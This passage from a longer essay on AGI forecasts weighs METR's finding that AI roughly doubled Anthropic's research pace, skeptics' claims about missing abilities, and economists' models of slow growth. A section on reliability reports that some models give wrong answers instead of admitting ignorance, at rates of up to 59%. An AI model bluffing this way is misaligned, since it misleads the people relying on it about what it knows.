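Money could run short sooner. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Covering losses on that scale depends on investors who expect the trend to continue, and they could end it by withdrawing their support if they lose confidence. AI companies would still have their revenue and existing chips, so the likely result is slower growth in computing, not a halt to research.

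Companies have largely used up the good text on the internet, but reasoning models learn from problems with checkable answers, and companies can write more of those. For work that nobody can check automatically, data may well be the main limit on progress.

METR studied these obstacles with access to Anthropic's internal records and saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new methods would slow progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view changed several times as it received more information. Twelve months is also only a small part of the period to 2035.

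None of these limits looks likely to stop progress. If together they brought back the seven-month doubling, the dates in the table would be one to three years later. Governments or the companies could cause a longer delay by deciding to slow down. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so quoting a date from them without that condition misrepresents the forecast.

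### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Until November 2026, outsiders mostly had to rely on AI companies' own claims about how much AI was helping to build AI. Then METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which took no payment, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside the company from August 12 to October 29. They conducted about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

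The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score by estimating each question's difficulty and each model's ability. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. The data include three unreleased models, finished between July and October, that outsiders couldn't have counted.

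The interval covers only the uncertainty within METR's preferred analysis, so it makes the result look more certain than it is. Other reasonable analysis choices gave speed-ups from 1.1, which is hardly any, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up, or may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. These estimates concern clearly specified tasks, and Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's warning that messier work may not have sped up as much.

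METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. At 1.9 times the normal pace, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as normal. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) arrived at the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and moved their forecasts earlier because of it.

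Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything non-public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help competitors go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The finding still deserves more trust than an ordinary company claim, since METR saw the hidden evidence and the result was awkward for Anthropic. The company had said in August that its models had not yet doubled its pace of progress, a warning line in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, called it plausible that the July models had already crossed that line.

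Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) shows how large gains for individuals can shrink to a modest gain for the company. Anthropic reported that its contributors were producing eight times as much code as before 2025. If research needs code and other work in equal shares, and AI helps only with the code, then in a standard economic model a researcher's output is 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as high. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which AI doesn't supply. Kwa uses researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that progress depends on labor raised to the power 0.55. The company's overall speed-up is then 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8.

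Kwa lists reasons why even this could be too high. AI writes longer code than people do for the same task, and programmers use it to build things they otherwise wouldn't have built. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the model, but its result is close to the one METR later reached from benchmark scores. By the same formula, a twelvefold productivity gain would make a company almost four times as fast, well above what METR measured. The staff are probably overestimating their gain, as the programmers in METR's trial did.

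OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026) gives the company's own figures for how often its agents finish staff-assigned research tasks without help.

| Task or type of work | Earlier | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% in March | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% in March | 35% |

Success also varies greatly by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These are real jobs inside a leading company, so the complaint that METR's tasks are artificial mostly doesn't apply to them. Success rates at least doubled in seven months, but performance on real work lags far behind the benchmark. METR's tests had already shown models succeeding half the time on 12-hour tasks in February, while OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour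 jobs in October. OpenAI also warns that as agents improve, staff may give them different tasks, which makes the trend hard to interpret.

OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's people or 30% of its computing power, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By Greenblatt's formula, the figure for people means that the agents speed up research by about 1.3 times, and the figure for computing power means about 1.2 times. The answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, and people may be reluctant to give up colleagues. Even so, they point to the lower end of METR's range. Most of the staff also said that the key ideas behind OpenAI's latest models still came from people.

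A research speed-up brings the expected date of AGI forward even if the speed-up never grows. Suppose someone at the end of 2026 expects AGI in 2040, after 14 years of ordinary progress. If research now doubles in speed and stays there, those 14 years take seven, and the date becomes 2033. At 1.4 times, the figure for all developers, it becomes 2036. At 1.1 times, it is still 2039. Whether this person expects AGI in the near term therefore depends on which of METR's analyses they accept.

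The more dramatic forecasts assume that the speed-up compounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards an explosion afterwards. A company that has already roughly doubled its pace by adding AI labor has refuted the strictest view of bottlenecks, that extra labor is nearly useless without more computing power, but it hasn't shown that the next doubling will come as easily. Davidson still thinks computing power could become the bottleneck later.

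### How far the premises reach

Expecting AGI by the mid-2030s requires only the first three premises. Even if AI stopped helping researchers, the time horizon would still reach ten working years by 2032 on the older trend. Doubts about METR's Anthropic study, even if well founded, therefore count against AGI by 2027 but have little bearing on whether it arrives by 2035.

The first premise is close to certain, so the probability depends mainly on the other two. Someone might give a 50% chance that the measured gains will extend to most cognitive work, including work that is hard to check, and a 60% chance that progress will last long enough. Multiplying these gives 30%, three times Ben's estimate. To reach 0.1% with equal probabilities for both premises, Ana would have to give each about 3%. That would mean being almost sure both that AI's gains will stay confined to programming and mathematics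 and that a seven-year trend is about to break.

This evidence doesn't establish a date for AGI. The table's dates run from 2027 to 2032, it is still unsettled which horizon matters, and the reliability objection can add up to seven years. In August 2026, Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI able to replace a company's programmers would arrive by June 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by October 2070. The evidence is compatible with a forecast that wide or a narrower one, but anyone who confidently names a year is relying on more than the trend.

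A skeptic has more room to lower the 50% than any other figure in the argument. Someone who thinks AI lacks an essential ability, such as learning continually on the job, and that more of the same training won't supply it, can choose a much lower figure without disputing any of METR's measurements.

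## The argument that current AI lacks an essential ability

Some skeptics argue that general intelligence requires some ability X, that present methods don't produce X however much computing power companies add, and that nobody knows how long it will take to find a method that does. If they are right, AI could keep improving at everything METR measures without ever becoming general.

People who make this argument disagree about which ability is missing. The best-known candidates are continual learning, learning from few examples, a model of the physical world, reliability, and inventing new ideas. Some of these candidates have held up much better than others.

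### Learning after training

Continual learning means permanently improving through experience without losing older skills. A language model stops doing this when its developer finishes training it, because its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) then stay fixed. Further training on new material tends to damage old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, presses this objection hardest. His 2022 research program, the Alberta Plan, aims to build an agent that learns at every moment, with no separate training period. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models were a dead end, because they learn to imitate people and then can't learn on the job. Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, has a similar complaint about memory. He objects that models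 work within a fixed window of text and learn nothing from new experiences, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

Suppose the desk system starts work at a law firm. A new lawyer spends months learning the preferences of particular partners and judges, such as who dislikes footnotes. The system can't update its weights with this knowledge, but it can write it down. At 400 words per working day, a year of notes comes to about 100,000 words, which several current models can read at once. Notes are a poor substitute for skills that nobody can put into words, such as sensing that a client is about to settle. Nobody knows how much of a lawyer's work depends on such skills.

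Some apparent failures of memory have turned out to be easy to fix. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) concerns a set of puzzle games on which its model GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly. The official test software discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarized old material instead of cutting it off. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, and GPT-5.6 Sol now solved all six. Its overall score was 38.3%, against 7.8% on the official test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. (That is nearly a fivefold rise, so the "tripled" in OpenAI's title must refer to a different comparison.)

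The model still forgets everything when the game ends, so this isn't continual learning in Sutton's sense. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025) thought that true continual learning probably wouldn't need larger models, but that its difficulty was unknown because the field had only recently recognized it as an important obstacle. That is still a fair description. The lack of continual learning had been Patel's main reason for expecting slower progress, and Mowshowitz lists him among those who shortened their forecasts in November 2026.

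### Learning from few examples

Data efficiency is how little practice a system needs to reach a given level of skill. François Chollet, who devised the ARC benchmarks, based his 2019 definition of intelligence on it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the video game StarCraft II to illustrate how much more practice AI needs than people do. DeepMind's AlphaStar studied records of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had 23 years of practice. By those figures, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

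The comparison favors people, because AlphaStar began with no knowledge of anything but StarCraft, while a human beginner has spent years using their eyes and hands and playing other games. A fairer test gives an unfamiliar game to a model that already knows a great deal, as Chollet's latest benchmark does.

The first two ARC benchmarks show a few examples of colored grids changing according to a hidden rule, and the test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 instead provides small turn-based games without any instructions, not even the goal. People solved all 135 of them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. The standard is the second-best of ten first-time players, and an AI's score on each level is

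(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 100%. An AI that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1%, so trying everything scores almost nothing. At the launch in March 2026 no leading model reached 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which researchers had built it special software, and 0% on an unfamiliar one, which is just what Chollet's view predicts.

| Benchmark | Launched | Early scores | Solved, or nearly | Time taken |
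|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% (GPT-3) | December 2024: OpenAI's o3, 87.5% | 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Under 5% | By July 2026: GPT-5.6, over 90% | 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% | September 2026: GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% if it keeps its reasoning, 62.7% on the standard test | Under 6 months |

If Astra's 62.7% score were the same on every level, it would mean Astra used about 26% more actions than the second-best person. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In July, Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the score had risen from 0.43% to 7.8% in three months, and guessed that models would saturate the test by the end of the year, but they did so in about two months.

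Smaller systems have improved too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The winning entry ran on open-source AI without internet access, according to the winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that a high score shows a model has grasped the intended idea. In 2025 her team had models state the rules behind their answers to simple ARC-style puzzles. Some models were as accurate as people, but they relied more often than people did on surface features of the grids that happened to give the right answer. Shortcuts are a less likely explanation for Astra's result, because a trick that works on one level often fails on the next, and later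 levels count for more. But companies can train on similar puzzles once a benchmark is famous, which makes ARC-AGI-3 better evidence about games than about jobs.

Chollet doesn't treat these results as AGI, and he has never presented passing ARC as sufficient for it. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats his 2024 remark that OpenAI had set progress towards AGI back five to ten years by drawing the industry into language models. But by August 2025 he had cut his own estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five.

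### A model of the physical world

A world model predicts what will happen next, including the results of one's own actions. LeCun thinks that language models lack one and that extending them won't provide it. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to build world models, so he has a financial stake in this view, as OpenAI does in the opposite one.

His favorite argument, which IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reported again in November 2026, compares the data a large model trains on with the data a child sees. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (roughly, words) of three bytes each, or about 100 terabytes with generous rounding. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, which comes to 115 terabytes. A small child has therefore seen as much data as the largest model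 has read, and LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The numbers are right, but they don't support as strong a conclusion as he draws. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, so bytes of video and bytes of text aren't comparable. People blind from birth develop full human intelligence with almost none of those 115 terabytes. The leading companies already train on images as well as text, so even if the conclusion is true, it doesn't apply to the systems they are building. The arithmetic also conflicts with the complaint about data efficiency, because if a four-year-old has taken in as much data as a frontier model, the child hasn't learned from very little.

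LeCun's better evidence is what AI still can't do. In Seoul in October 2026, he pointed out that nobody has built a robot that can do a new task without training, or a car that can drive itself anywhere, though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). The Taiwanese financial site cnyes reported a smaller example from an interview he gave earlier in the year. When asked whether to walk to a car wash 100 meters away, many models recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

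He proposes a system that predicts an abstract summary of the next state of the world instead of every detail. If you push an open bottle of water, you can predict that it may fall over without knowing which way it will fall or how the reflections on the glass will change. LeWorldModel, a system of this kind from March 2026 with only 15 million parameters, succeeded 96% of the time on a simple pushing task and planned up to about 50 times faster than earlier methods. These results are promising, but nobody has shown that the approach works in a setting as complex as a kitchen.

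Language models have done some of what LeCun said they couldn't. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, which it used to keep track of the game and plan its moves. Those rules are a world model, but only of a world with discrete turns and exact rules, and LeCun accepts that language models do well at predictable sequences such as code and mathematics. Robots have improved too. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But that is one task in a factory, and a robot that still fails at it 4% of the time isn't close to being able to fix any sink.

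The objection is therefore strong against HLMI and full automation of labor, but much weaker against AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, since that definition leaves out physical work.

### Reliability

A reliable system gets things right nearly every time and detects when it can't. Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks alone won't achieve this, and that AI needs to combine them with explicit rules and symbols. LeCun agrees that current AI lacks this reliability but disagrees with Marcus's solution. In the interview that cnyes reported, he said he didn't think language models could become reliable and safe.

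He has supported this by arguing that errors compound. If each step of an answer has a probability e of going irretrievably wrong, the chance that an answer of n steps is right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 steps is right only 37% of the time. This assumes that models never notice their mistakes. If a model catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, the answer is right 90% of the time. Reasoning models do correct themselves, and they have written proofs far longer than this formula would allow with a fixed error rate.

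In recent tests, some models guessed far more often than others. When GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). In October the figure was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

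Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. If one gives a wrong answer to 59% of the rest, it will make about 24 errors, while one that does so 4% of the time will make one or two. A lawyer could work with the second model, but would have to check everything the first produced.

One of the strongest models in the world bluffs more often than not, which counts against the optimists. But the four language models' bluffing rates range from 4% to 59%, and the lowest rate counts against the claim that guessing is built into language models. Declining to answer is only part of reliability, though, because a reliable model must also be able to do the work.

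Marcus was partly right about how the improvement would come about. Astra's shorthand of logical rules is close to what he has asked for, and computer-checked proofs combine a neural network with a strict symbolic program. But he wrongly expected that researchers would have to build in the symbols by hand.

### New ideas

The forum post's writer asked in November 2025 why, in the trillions of words language models had produced, there was "not one example" of a correct and novel idea in any academic field. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem about networks, and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

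Skeptics can fall back on the narrower claim that AI is good at applying known techniques but can't invent new ones. According to Faisal, ARC Prize accepts that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalized them, but it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test what it calls the invention gap. In a DeepMind paper, Tom Zahavy similarly concludes that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius. Demis Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity. Kanchwala (2026) calls this the Einstein Test in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

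No AI has passed such a test, but almost no physicist would either. Most definitions of AGI require it to match a skilled professional, and most skilled professionals spend their careers applying techniques that other people invented. The lack of Einstein-like invention is therefore a reason to doubt superintelligence, but hardly a reason to doubt that a machine could do a lawyer's job.

### Optimists who also expect breakthroughs

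Many people who think AGI is near agree that current AI is missing something. The investor Paul Graham, whom Mowshowitz quotes, noticed that AI insiders think they need several new discoveries but expect them to come, because discoveries have come at a steady rate so far.

Hassabis is the clearest example. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the unsolved problems. In December 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years, but by August 2026 he expected it in two to three. He told the Wall Street Journal's magazine, "I'm updating nearer and nearer," in a profile that Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reproduces. By AGI he means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, which is a demanding standard.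 He has also admitted that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public pay attention, and he is now chief scientist of Google's parent company. Both are reasons to give his dates less weight.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalize far worse than people and that scaling them up a hundredfold wouldn't transform them. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was five to 20 years away.

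Even LeCun's disagreement is more about method than about date. In January 2025 he expected a new paradigm to replace language models within three to five years. In 2026 he predicted that by early 2027 the need for one would be obvious to everybody, though he added that this didn't mean anyone would have the solution by then. After the results of autumn 2026, that prediction looks likely to be wrong.

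### A probability below one in a thousand

The forum post's writer goes much further than any of these researchers, and puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at "significantly less than" 1 in 1,000. A footnote gives less than 1 in 5,000 by the end of 2034. This is Ana's position, but supported by an argument with five premises.

| Premise in November 2025 | A year later |
|---|---|
| Scaling is physically impossible. By a calculation of the philosopher Toby Ord, expanding reinforcement learning by as much again would take five times the world's yearly electricity | Models improved greatly without any such expansion |
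| AI can't learn from video as it learns from text | Still a serious problem, and one that LeCun's company exists to solve |
| Most skills have no large dataset. Privacy rules out recordings of psychotherapy, for example | Still true, but less important if models can learn from few examples |
| AI can't adapt to change with little data | False for ARC-AGI-3's games, unsettled for most jobs |
| No language model has produced a correct new idea | False |

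The premises seemed more plausible when the writer published them, so it would be unfair to judge the post only by what happened next. But even if all five had been true, they wouldn't have supported the number.

The argument's premises are about scaling up the methods of 2025. AGI could also come from a new method, and the writer admits not knowing when that might happen, saying that the knowledge might arrive soon or might take much longer than 100 years, and "Who knows?" If the knowledge were equally likely to arrive in any of the next 1,000 years, which is a very pessimistic assumption for someone who doesn't know, the chance of it arriving in the first seven would be 0.7%, seven times the writer's upper limit of 0.1%. In another footnote, the writer claims to have "no qualms" with people who have no idea when AGI will come, but people who really have no idea can't put the chance of it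 coming within seven years below 0.1%.

A more promising way to reach 0.1% is to multiply the probabilities of several required breakthroughs. If AGI needs five, each with a 25% chance of arriving in time, the chance of getting all five is about 0.1%. But this works only if the breakthroughs are independent, and they aren't, because the same companies are working on all of them with the same money, chips and AI assistants. If there is a 10% chance that research goes so well that each breakthrough becomes 80% likely, that possibility alone contributes about 3.3% to the chance of getting all five.

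As in Ana's case, the chance that the argument is mistaken limits how low the probability of AGI can go. Suppose the writer was 95% sure that the premises were true and ruled out AGI by 2032, and would give AGI a 10% chance by then if the argument failed. The writer's overall probability should then be at least 0.5%. To get down to 0.1%, the writer would have to be 99% sure of the whole argument, and one of its premises was plainly false within a year.

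### What a missing ability implies about dates

Earlier claims about what AI couldn't do are a guide to how long such gaps last.

| Claim | Who and when | Overtaken |
|---|---|---|
| A program that could beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence | Douglas Hofstadter, 1979 | 1997, by Deep Blue |
| No amount of text would teach a model that an object on a table moves when you push the table | LeCun, January 2022 | By early 2023, by OpenAI's models |
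| Bigger language models alone wouldn't solve ARC-AGI-1 | Chollet, June 2024 | Not overtaken, but o3 solved it with a new training method in December 2024 |

These examples are selective, and skeptics could list claims that have held up, such as LeCun's about cars that can drive anywhere. Hofstadter's mistake even supports the skeptics, because Deep Blue passed a test that seemed to require general intelligence without having any. Chollet's claim is the most instructive because he was right that AI lacked an ability and that scale wouldn't supply it, yet AI gained that ability six months later.

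A simple model shows how little "something is missing" settles. Suppose AGI needs three more breakthroughs, which arrive at random but at a steady average rate. The chance of getting all three by the end of 2035 depends on that rate:

| Average time between breakthroughs | Chance of three by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 58% |
| 10 years | 6% |
| 30 years | 0.4% |

Breakthroughs have recently come roughly every three years, if the list includes the transformer (the network design behind today's models) in 2017, large-scale pre-training around 2020, training on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. The remaining breakthroughs may be harder, and nobody knows whether three is the right number of them. So this argument can reasonably move someone from Chloe's 60% to Ben's 10%, or somewhat below it. To reach 0.1%, Ana would have to be certain that breakthroughs will come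 only once every 47 years or so.

She would also need to be sure that AGI requires the missing ability, since a system that did nearly all cognitive work without it would still meet most definitions of AGI. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter on Mowshowitz's post, was "more sure" than ever in September 2025 that language models wouldn't scale to AGI, arguing that whatever they do inside isn't general intelligence. Ruthenis still gave a probability of about 20% to language models becoming a transformative technology or something worse.

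## The argument that the economy will change slowly even if AGI arrives

Suppose AI gains the abilities it now lacks, and in 2032 a company starts selling a system that does the work of lawyers, accountants and programmers better than nine in ten professionals. Many economists would still expect the economy of 2040 to look much like today's, only somewhat richer. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that AI could become this capable, but they deny that it would spread quickly or produce extraordinary growth. They support their case with numbers that readers can check.

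### Acemoglu's calculation of 2024

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* contains the calculation that most later ones copy or criticize. It uses the economist Charles Hulten's theorem that when some tasks become cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the cost saving on them. Acemoglu estimated both quantities for the following ten years.

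| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could help with | 19.9% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating within ten years | 23% |
| Labor saved on each automated task | 27% |
| Labor's share of what a task costs | 57% |

Multiplying 19.9% by 23% gives 4.6% of all tasks. Multiplying 27% by 57% gives a saving of 15.4% on each of those tasks. The total gain is 4.6% of 15.4%, or 0.71% over ten years, about 0.07% a year.

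Acemoglu's arithmetic is right, but the inputs describe the AI of 2023 and earlier. The 27% is an average from two experiments, one with professionals using ChatGPT to write and one with customer-support staff. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm typically had to pay for a custom system for each use. A firm can now use one general model for hundreds of tasks, so the fixed cost per task is much lower. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps his framework but uses newer studies and counts more occupations. It estimates a gain of 1.5% by 2035, about twice his.

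Even very generous assumptions don't produce explosive growth. If AI could help with half of all tasks, 80% of those were worth automating and AI saved 60% of the labor on them, productivity would rise by 13.7% in ten years, or 1.3% a year. That would raise America's usual growth rate by more than half, but growth would still be far below 10% a year.

The formula doesn't work for AGI, since Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. If the first three inputs are 100%, so that AI does all labor for free, the formula gives a gain of 57%. That can't be right, because a firm with free workers could employ as many as its buildings and machines allowed. Acemoglu also set aside the chance that AI would transform science, which he thought unlikely to matter within ten years. His estimate was a fair answer to people who expected chatbots to double growth, but it is almost no guide to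 the effects of a machine that can do nearly all cognitive work.

### The work that remains

For large changes, economists base their argument on bottlenecks. Suppose a legal case takes eight hours of research and drafting and two hours of meeting the client and appearing in court. A lawyer who works 40 hours a week can handle four cases. If AI does all the research and drafting, the lawyer can handle twenty, five times as many. A faster AI wouldn't raise that number, because each case still takes two hours of the lawyer's time.

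If an economy needs its tasks in fixed proportions and AI makes a share s of them free, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − s) times its original level. The growth rate depends on how long that rise takes.

| Share of work AI makes free | Rise in output | Growth a year if it takes 30 years | Growth a year if it takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third | 1.5 times | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Half | 2 times | 2.3% | 7.2% |
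| 80% | 5 times | 5.5% | 17.5% |
| 95% | 20 times | 10.5% | 34.9% |

These rates come on top of ordinary growth, and they last only until AI has taken over its share of the work. After that, the economy grows as fast as people get better at the remaining work. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed in the 1960s that a string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in Beethoven's day. The things machines make cheap shrink as a share of spending, and work that improves slowly makes up more of it. Although computers are used everywhere, information technology has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% of the US economy since 1985.

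Someone who expects AI to take over a third of the work in 30 years and someone who expects it to take over 80% in ten can use the same formula and get annual growth of 1.4% and 17.5%, because they disagree about how much work AI will take over and how quickly.

The formula also assumes that people move to the work AI can't do. If the firm's researchers and drafters can't learn to persuade a jury, and its courtroom lawyers were already busy, automating all the drafting won't let the firm take on any more cases.

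### Jones and Tonetti's model

Stanford growth economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) fit this idea to historical data in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They treat the economy as a long list of tasks, each done by people or machines. The elasticity of substitution measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and at one or above, no task is essential. Their main estimate is 0.3, so a shortage in one task (a "weak link") holds back everything else.

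By the economists' measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people therefore shrank from 67% to 19%, or by about 1.7% a year, close to the rate at which incomes grew. The economists' best historical point is that America has already automated most of the work people did in 1950, and growth stayed ordinary. That took 73 years, though, and doing it again in ten would be new.

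The two economists also estimate that if businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never given them new tasks, at least 87% of the growth in productivity would not have happened.

The data are less reliable than the theory. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list about 150 tasks for each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement". They find that in private business, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation was twice the true pace, that figure falls to 0.1 points.

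They then simulate a future in which machines take over research as well as production. In one version, AI continues the pattern seen in private business since 1950. In the other, the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has.

| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
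| Growth later on | 2.5% in 2075 | Over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do everything | Growth explodes, but not for at least 75 years | Incomes become infinite before 2060 |

If people keep doing 3% of tasks permanently, growth in both versions eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the private business version, these futures would look the same for 75 years.

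The computer version already overstates American growth in 2026, which forecasters expect to be about 2.6%, not 6%. Both versions also assume that machines take over tasks at a pace based on history, whereas someone who expects AGI by 2035 thinks machines will take over most desk work in a few years. The simulations therefore show what would happen if that person were wrong about AI.

A simpler calculation in the same paper comes closer. About two thirds of national income goes to workers, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of that pays for work a person could do remotely with a computer. They calculate that output would rise by only 18% if AI did all of this work with infinite productivity. Infinite productivity in software alone, which is 2% of the economy, would raise output by less than 1%.

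That 18% assumes that none of the displaced desk workers takes another job. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and doubled the labor there, the same formula would give a rise of about 48%. Spread over 15 years and added to ordinary growth of 2% a year, that would bring growth to 4.7% a year. This is a cautious estimate for AGI without robots, and growth could be higher, because it leaves out the extra machines firms would buy and anything the AI invented.

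Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that the weak links that delay AI's benefits may also bring its harms sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one link, while growth requires improving nearly all of them. For example, an attacker could use a superhuman AI programmer to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

### Why growth might stay below 10%

Ben Moll of the London School of Economics and Alex Imas reach almost the same figure by a different argument. In their September 2026 essay, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, they call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and say they think an explosion in its abilities is already happening. Yet they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline.

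They advise readers to think about how rich a country will be before thinking about its growth rate. Being twice as rich in 15 years sounds enormous but takes growth of only 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, a country becomes ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

Moll and Imas concede that a textbook growth model with harmless-looking numbers will produce an explosion, because machines that replace workers remove the scarcest input. They object that several hidden assumptions must all hold:

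- Firms automate quickly, and in the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI makes. If contracts become free, clients may spend the savings on nursing care and houses by the sea.
- Somebody can afford the extra output, and firms invest in producing it, even if many workers have lost their wages.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research so thoroughly that technology itself improves explosively.

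Each of these could fail, and the one about spending is the most underrated. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas described a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. People might want more of these as they get richer, which would enlarge the slow part of the economy just as AI made the rest cheap.

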